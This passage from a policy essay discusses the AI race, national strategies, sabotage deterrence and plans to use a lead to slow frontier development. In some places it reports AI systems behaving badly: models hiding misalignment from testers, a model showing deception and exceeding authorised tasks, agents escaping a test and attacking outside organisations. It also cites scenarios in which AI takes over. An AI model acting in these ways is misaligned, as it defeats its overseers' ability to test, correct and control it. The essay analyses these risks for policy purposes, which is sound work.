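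It also doesn't limit how fast anyone may go, so in Gan's model the companies have the same reasons to race as before. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and companies policing themselves. The government had everyone who mattered in the American industry together, and could have proposed a common pace that none of them would adopt alone. It chose not to, and so far has made little use of its power to stop everyone at once.

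### China: cautious words and little published testing

China's 2017 plan aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030, but its recent policy puts more weight on using AI than on reaching superintelligence. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI use among people and businesses to exceed 70% by 2027. A month earlier, Beijing proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. Open Magazine reports that China rejects the view that AI governance is a contest others must stop it from winning.

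Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that people linked to the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence. They add that the US government hasn't raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chip sales to China. Public statements can't rule out a secret programme, and some Chinese executives do talk about superintelligence, including Alibaba's chief executive, who named it as a goal in 2025.

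The Chinese government has more power to stop its companies than the US government does. In 2020 it halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. Since August 2023, companies have also had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, though they don't need this approval for a model that only they use. The technical standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, most of which concern forbidden or unlawful content, and requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer.

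Chinese developers do a good deal of testing before release, but much of it is for political control. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Yet in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai all got an F for risk assessment, partly because they publish so little. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China isn't racing for dominance, these grades may instead reflect ordinary competition, or a government that cares more about what chatbots say than about whether anyone can control them.

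### Hanford and the civilian reactors

The American nuclear industry allows a rough comparison between a state that regulated itself and companies that had an outside regulator. Hanford, in Washington State, made the plutonium for the Trinity and Nagasaki bombs. Workers extracted it by dissolving spent uranium fuel in acid, which released radioactive iodine-131 up the chimneys. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so waiting another 40 days to dissolve the fuel would have cut the release by 97%. In 1945 the managers wanted plutonium too urgently to wait. A later official reconstruction put that year's release at about 555,000 curies.

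Releases fell by more than 90% within two years, mainly because the managers let the fuel cool for longer. They did this without an outside regulator, once the war was over and they were less rushed. In December 1949, three months after the United States detected the first Soviet bomb test, Hanford deliberately processed fuel that had cooled for only 16 days. The Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air. This experiment, the "Green Run", released about 8,000 curies of iodine. Nobody told the people living nearby, who found out in 1986.

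The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a civilian power station, released about 15 curies, roughly a five-hundredth as much. It led to public inquiries and new rules for the whole industry.

A 1974 law gave civilian reactors an independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but the weapons plants kept answering to the agency that ran them. Civilian reactors like Three Mile Island's had strong containment buildings, but the N Reactor at the Hanford weapons plant, which made plutonium and electricity, had none. The Energy Department shut it down for safety work in 1987, after Chernobyl, and never restarted it. Hanford also has 177 underground tanks of radioactive waste, dozens of which have probably leaked. In 1988 Congress created an outside safety board for the weapons plants that could make recommendations but not issue orders.

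The comparison exaggerates the effect of regulation. A plant that dissolves fuel will release more radioactive material than a power station that keeps it sealed, whoever is in charge, and standards everywhere were lower in 1945 than in 1979. The harm from Hanford is also uncertain. In 2002, a large government-funded study found no link between people's estimated childhood doses and later thyroid disease, although its critics thought the dose estimates were too rough to rule one out.

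The secrecy and the missing containment building are harder to explain away. In both cases, the state exempted itself from something it expected of private companies because of the Cold War. But American AI companies don't have a regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission either, so Hanford is a better argument for outside regulation than for leaving AI to companies.

### Would a state race defeat itself?

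Some critics think a government that races for a decisive strategic advantage will fail to achieve its own goals. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that supporters of such a race usually make: superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, and governments are rational enough to know this. They argue that these same assumptions make the race a bad idea, for three reasons.

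First, the rival knows what it stands to lose and may attack before the leader finishes. Second, rushing makes the winner more likely to lose control of its system, in which case nobody wins. Third, a project powerful enough to dominate every foreign army could also dominate the courts, legislature and voters at home, so a democracy that won the race might cease to be a democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two sides face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would do better by racing whatever the other did. Each prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back, and races only because it fears that the other won't. The remedy is then verification, such as monitoring the large data centres needed for training.

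Someone can accept all three dangers and still support racing. If the US government thinks China will go ahead regardless, it has to compare the dangers of its own project with those of China's, and it may trust itself more. Verification might also fail. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors couldn't easily count. The argument against racing is therefore strongest while training still needs enormous data centres.

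#### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang develop the first danger into a theory of deterrence. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival close to dominance would start by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on its data centres or power supply, and as a last resort bomb them. If every state expects this, none should try to gain dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore opposes a Manhattan Project for AI, which a rival would almost certainly notice and have strong reason to sabotage.

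The theory depends on how strongly a rival believes that winning the race would let the leader subjugate it. Suppose a government values the present situation at 0, subjugation at −500 and nuclear war at −1,000, and that sabotage would work half the time. If the government is certain that the leader will otherwise subjugate it, sabotage is worthwhile as long as the chance of starting a war is below 33%. If it thinks the chance of subjugation is only 20%, the limit falls to about 5%. A leader that convincingly claims AI will let it dominate the world therefore gives its rival reason to take more risk to stop it.

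Rendall and colleagues are unsure that governments would act. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, and officials who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. The researchers think this could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. But much of that progress would be better software inside a company, which a rival might not see in time.

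Sabotage may also achieve too little. Wrecking a training run delays a project by months, but copies of the code and the people who wrote it survive. The threat of sabotage might also encourage the wrong precautions. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller lists three ways to prevent an attack: protecting the project, threatening retaliation and reassuring the rival. Hiding the project to protect it would shut out evaluators who might notice that it was unsafe, whereas being open about it to reassure the rival would let them in.

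Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable, because the dangerous period is when nobody knows how close anyone is. Her argument depends on transparency as much as speed. Miles Brundage replies in effect that fierce competition is already making companies cut corners, and a state that feared sabotage would probably be less open than those companies are.

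### Should the West have a single project?

A government could go beyond funding and merge the leading Western developers into one project. This would end the race between them, which is currently closer than the race with China. The project could pool researchers and chips, protect its models better against theft, and stop development without losing customers to a Western rival. Safety staff would have to convince one set of leaders instead of several.

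Armstrong and colleagues' model illustrates how merging companies into a government project could affect the risk of disaster. Suppose four Western companies and one Chinese developer race with an enmity of 0.5, all know each other's capabilities, and capability matters as much as cutting corners. The chance of disaster is 67%. Merging the four Western companies leaves two teams and lowers the chance to 42%. But Beijing could reasonably see an American government project as a bid for dominance, and if that raises enmity to 1, the chance returns to 67%. The model assumes the merged team is no stronger than any one of its members, so it leaves out the benefit of a longer lead, which could be large.

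A single national project would also remove some of the present checks. Companies hire each other's disillusioned staff, publish research that others can test, and sometimes find faults in each other's models. A national project would probably classify most of its work. If its leaders made a mistake about alignment, there might be no independent team with an equally capable model to notice it. If the project succeeded, whoever controlled it would have no domestic rival, so the race could end in the dictatorship that OpenAI's founders had feared from a private company.

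The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* reports a more practical objection from participants in its debate, who thought that competition between private firms gave the United States an advantage over China, as it had over the Soviet Union. They doubted, however, that leading in technology would automatically bring military strength. A slow state monopoly might be safer than several fast companies, but a government that wanted a monopoly in order to win the race would be unlikely to find a slow one appealing.

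Companies can all be held to one standard without being merged. In the essay collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards on its members, mainly to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Only members would have access to government contracts and valuable markets. The cartel could also set minimum safety tests while leaving several developers to check each other's work. The Pentagon already attaches conditions to its contracts, but these are "any lawful use" and a new model within 30 days.

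## Using a lead to slow down: the plan and its record

If no government sets a common pace, a developer that wants more time for safety could try to gain it by getting ahead of its rivals. It would move fast through the safer stages of AI development, slow down just before the most dangerous one, and use the months before a rival catches up to make its next system safe. This plan appeals to people who worry as much about a reckless developer winning as about the race itself. It also gives developers that are already racing a socially acceptable reason to continue.

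### Versions of the plan

OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, covers what OpenAI would do if another project were ahead. It warns that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with good values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

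Suppose a careful project is two months ahead of OpenAI and eight months ahead of everyone else. If OpenAI joins it, the project's lead grows to eight months. But OpenAI decides whether the other project is careful enough and close enough to success. When several companies are within months of each other, each can honestly believe that the others should be helping it. OpenAI has never announced invoking the clause. Reuters reported that OpenAI's directors approached Anthropic about a merger in November 2023, but they had just dismissed Sam Altman and needed a new chief executive.

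Anthropic's case for working at the frontier depends less on gaining time to slow down later. Amodei writes that a leading company has more influence in moving others towards good practices, though a company in second place can still do it. He says the aim is not to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is drawing other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better practices. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate.

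Aschenbrenner applied the plan to a country. He argued that if the United States had a two-year lead, it could use part of that time for extra alignment work at the most dangerous stage.

The AI Futures Project has described the plan in a series of stories. Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* follows a leading company called OpenBrain to two endings. In one, the company races on and humanity loses control. In the other, it discovers that its most capable model is misaligned and shuts it down. It can do so without losing its lead partly because the government uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to give it other American companies' computing power. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, from January 2026, instead gives OpenBrain two strong rivals that are only a month behind, which would leave it almost no time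 to slow down.

### What the AI Futures Project thinks a lead is worth

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* compared several ways for the United States to respond to the approach of superintelligence. One of them, "burn the lead", is the purest form of the plan to use a lead to slow down. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, gives estimates from Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, in which the dangerous period runs from AI that fully automates coding to AI that could take over the world.

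| Plan | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed | About 12 months | 25% |
| The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | About 13 months | 40% |
| Domestic regulation slows American companies | About 18 months | 45% |
| A verified deal with China slows both countries | About 6 years | 72% |

Lifland estimates that the first extra month raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 15 percentage points, and that the next five months raise it by only five, though he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures. Extra time alone can't explain that difference. Companies racing at full speed might devote as little as 1% of their resources to safety, so a company that uses its lead to slow down is probably also doing more safety work each month. The estimate may also reflect the kind of leaders who would choose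 to slow down. If so, much of the benefit comes from taking safety seriously, which a company could do without a lead.

The scenario's writers disagree widely about how likely misaligned AI is to take over even if the leader uses its lead to slow down, with estimates ranging from about 20% to about 70%. They nevertheless call the plan better than an all-out race "but still a bad plan".

#### The worked example from August 2026

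The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers how the US government could use the country's lead to slow all its frontier developers together. One option is to require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Another is to have outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government enforce a limit on it.

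In the example, the dangerous period takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Gan took both figures from the group for his model of racing companies. With a limit on risk, the chance falls to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that means a risk of roughly 1% a month for each. The group acknowledges that this limit is enormously high compared with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

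The limit also depends on how long the slowdown lasts, because extra months add risk unless the slowdown makes each month safer. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month reach a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months, which is no longer than the full-speed race. If pacing stretched the period to 30 months, the combined risk would reach 60%. To keep it at 40%, each company would have to keep its average risk below about 0.6% a month.

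### What has to go right

A developer can use a lead to slow down only if the lead exists and the developer knows how big it is. In an essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the lead at about seven. So the United States as a whole has more time to slow down than any one of its companies.

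These estimates rely heavily on released models, and positions can change quickly. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes how, in 2026, the announcement of Claude Mythos seemed to secure Anthropic's lead in coding. Soon afterwards, many people considered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equal to Opus 4.7, Anthropic's main public model at the time. A leader may pause for too long if it overestimates its lead, or never pause if it underestimates it.

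The leader can also lose its lead if rivals steal or imitate its models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of the leader's models, a practice called distillation.

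But stopping can also slow China, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks that if American companies stopped, China would need about a year to close its gap of four to eight months. It also suggests that the United States could end up with a larger lead by slowing down while it hurries to improve security, because racing ahead with poor security may just let China steal each new model.

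Next, the leader has to recognise when to slow down. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should start at about the point when companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether such pacing would be worthwhile today. They also worry that by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached the milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones. Anthropic and METR had similar difficulty deciding whether AI research had doubled in speed, and a company with such doubts can keep putting off the slowdown until the next model.

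Finally, the extra months have to lead to real improvements in safety. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that three months is nowhere near enough to solve alignment. A misaligned model that understands its situation might hide its misalignment until it no longer needs to, so developers can't rely on testing for failures and fixing them. They may have to abandon training runs and start again with a different design, perhaps several times. He thinks the work will probably take more than a year.

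A short pause could arguably achieve more than that. Near the end of the race, developers would have much more capable AI systems to help with safety research, so a month then might be worth far more than a month now. But this works only if developers can trust those systems, and they need the month partly to find out whether they can.

#### How a six-month lead shrinks

In this hypothetical example, a leader has reached the point just before the dangerous step and believes its nearest rival is six months behind. The losses below are invented, but each represents a problem a real leader could face.

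| What happens | Months lost | Months left |
|---|---|---|
| The leader judges its lead from released models | – | 6 |
| The rival turns out to have a better model that it hasn't released | 1 | 5 |
| The rival distils the leader's newest model | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| The leader's executives argue for a month about whether to stop | 1 | 2.5 |
| The leader keeps two weeks in reserve to avoid being overtaken | 0.5 | 2 |

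Only a third of the apparent lead is left for safety work. That is no longer enough time for Bostrom's hypothetical safety mechanism, which would take six months to design, build and test.

Theft could eliminate the remaining two months. If there is a one-in-four chance that the rival has stolen the leader's best model, the average time left falls to a month and a half. That average is misleading because the leader has either two months or none, and may not know which. A rival country with a tenth of the chips could run far fewer copies of the stolen model, so it might not fully match the leader, but it could still take the dangerous step.

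The leader can recover some time by keeping its new models and methods secret, so that its rival has nothing to copy. If the rival then advances at half its previous speed, as the AI Futures Project's estimate for China roughly implies, the two remaining months become four. Throughout that time, the leader could not sell the new models or let outside researchers help check them.

### What developers have actually held back

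Developers have delayed or restricted models several times. In most of these cases, they held back a product and kept working on the technology.

| Case | What the developer held back | Duration | Main reason | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude, 2022 | Public release | About a year | To avoid speeding up the race | The chance to launch the first popular chatbot |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Public release | About six months | Safety testing and training | Small, since no rival had an equal model |
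| Claude Mythos, 2026 | General release | No fixed end | Its skill at hacking | Sales to everyone outside a chosen group |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Part of a month | Its agents had escaped from a test | Some training time |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Planned October release | OpenAI shelved it and released a successor in November | Poor results in alignment tests | About a month without a new flagship |
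| Anthropic, November 2026 | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment | A large part of any lead over American rivals |
| Anthropic's waiting period, from November 2026 | Use of new frontier models in capability research | 14 days per model | To limit how fast AI improves itself | Probably a few days' progress per model |

#### Delaying a release

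Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began selling Claude only once the gap between it and public models had narrowed. This is close to the original plan, because Anthropic used its lead to study the model. But OpenAI started the AI boom by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the boom by a few months at most.

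OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. The GPT-4 system card reports that OpenAI asked forecasters how the launch might speed up the race, and they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI had the strongest model in the world and a safety reason to wait, but it released GPT-4 without the extra delay.

In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. A restricted release suits that problem because each week of delay gives defenders time to fix more flaws. It does much less to reduce the risk of losing control of a model, because the developer can still use the model internally, including to build the next one.

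Delaying a release can even help a developer race, because rivals can't distil a model they can't access, and the chips that would have served customers are free for research. The lost revenue would eventually slow the developer down, but a company with enough money could hold back its products for months while its internal models improved faster than before.

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, showing more deception than its predecessor and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is strong evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch for safety, even in a close race. It isn't an example of using a lead to slow down, though. A company with no lead might also refuse to sell a model that failed its tests, since such a model could embarrass the company or harm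 its customers.

#### Slowing development

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 interrupted the development of a model, but OpenAI was responding to an emergency, the agents' attack on Hugging Face and other organisations. The company still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the pause may have delayed a later model more than Astra.

Anthropic came closest to the plan when it postponed pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. The main purposes were to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, so part of the delay was for protecting the company's lead from theft.

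A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about a sixth of a nine-month lead over China. Amodei calls it very substantial for that reason, though it is tiny by Kokotajlo's standard of more than a year.

The real slowdown may also be shorter than six weeks, because Anthropic can keep improving its training methods while it waits. If those methods become twice as efficient every year, a training run that starts six weeks late gets about 8% more out of the same chips. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and was moving to the next stage on schedule. Another thought a fake pause would lose the company trust for very little gain, and a third expected that someone inside would expose it. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's training plans could determine whether the pause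 was real by checking when the run would otherwise have started and what the chips were used for instead.

Anthropic had raised $81 billion from its stock market debut eleven days before Amodei announced the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). With that much money, the company could easily afford to wait, though its new shareholders might have preferred it not to.

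Anthropic's 14-day waiting period addresses the feedback loop central to the argument for a decisive strategic advantage, in which each AI system speeds up work on the next. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The wait delays that research by a little over two days if the new model would let researchers work 20% faster, and by a week if it would double their speed.

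The rule therefore has a greater effect when progress is more explosive, which is when caution matters most. But two weeks is short. Amodei suggests that legislation might require 60 to 90 days, and the AI Futures Project has proposed letting companies use only models that are at least nine months old, a wait about twenty times as long as Anthropic's. Anthropic calls its rule experimental, and may learn from it whether a company can reliably separate capability research from other uses of a model, which it will need to know before anyone can enforce a longer wait.

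### Leaders who doubt that a lead is enough

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories included senior leaders, among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who also signed, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Axios reported that Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development.

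Amodei's first essay on pacing followed in September and proposed evaluators inside the companies, a pace set jointly by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China on safety. His November essay added an outline of American legislation that would let the government block the training or deployment of models that became more capable without becoming correspondingly safer.

On 30 November, the day that essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* likewise argues that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI.

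These are the people best placed to carry out the lead-then-slow plan. If they thought their lead would give them enough time, they would have less reason to ask governments for help or to accept limits on themselves. Their doubts fit Gan's finding that restraint by a single company achieves little.

Still, people who ask for a common pace give up little until somebody imposes one. In their letter, the employees ask for the tools to slow down, but they could disagree about when to use them. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and insists that authoritarian states must not build it first. He no longer expects one company's lead to provide enough time, but he still wants the United States and its allies to have a lead. In effect, he applies the plan to a country instead of a company. The country's lead is longer, and its government can make every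 domestic rival slow down too.

The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument for the United States slowing down first. China might follow its example, and if China raced ahead instead, the United States could speed up again. But the group thinks this would gain only about a year, while an international agreement could gain many. In its preferred scenario, a deal in which the United States and China inspect each other's data centres delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* points out that this deal also has a time limit, because arms control treaties eventually collapse and the roughly 1.5% of chips that inspectors fail to find could give a cheating country a decisive advantage after a decade or more.

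#### Would pacing protect the companies that ask for it?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for audits that a start-up can't afford, and a slower race gives the current leaders longer to profit from their position. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on advanced chips, which hold back his Chinese competitors.

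The reply is that a limit at the frontier mainly restricts the companies already there. Those further behind can keep advancing until they reach the limit, so the leaders would lose much of their advantage. The AI Futures Project expects dozens of companies to catch up under its preferred plan, and welcomes this because it would spread power more widely. Amodei also opposes two measures that an industry seeking protection might be expected to want. Mowshowitz notes that he is against a broad federal ban on stricter state laws and doesn't think obeying AI regulations should shield a company from lawsuits.

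Whether smaller companies can catch up depends partly on the kind of limit. If every company may use 5% of its computing power for capability research, one with ten times as many chips can still do ten times as much research, so the rule tends to preserve the existing ranking. A ceiling on capability would let smaller companies catch up. A limit on risk might too, but it would depend on assessors' judgement, and the AI Futures Project warns that a hostile government could use such judgements to punish a company it disliked. It considers fixed shares of computing power harder to abuse in this way.
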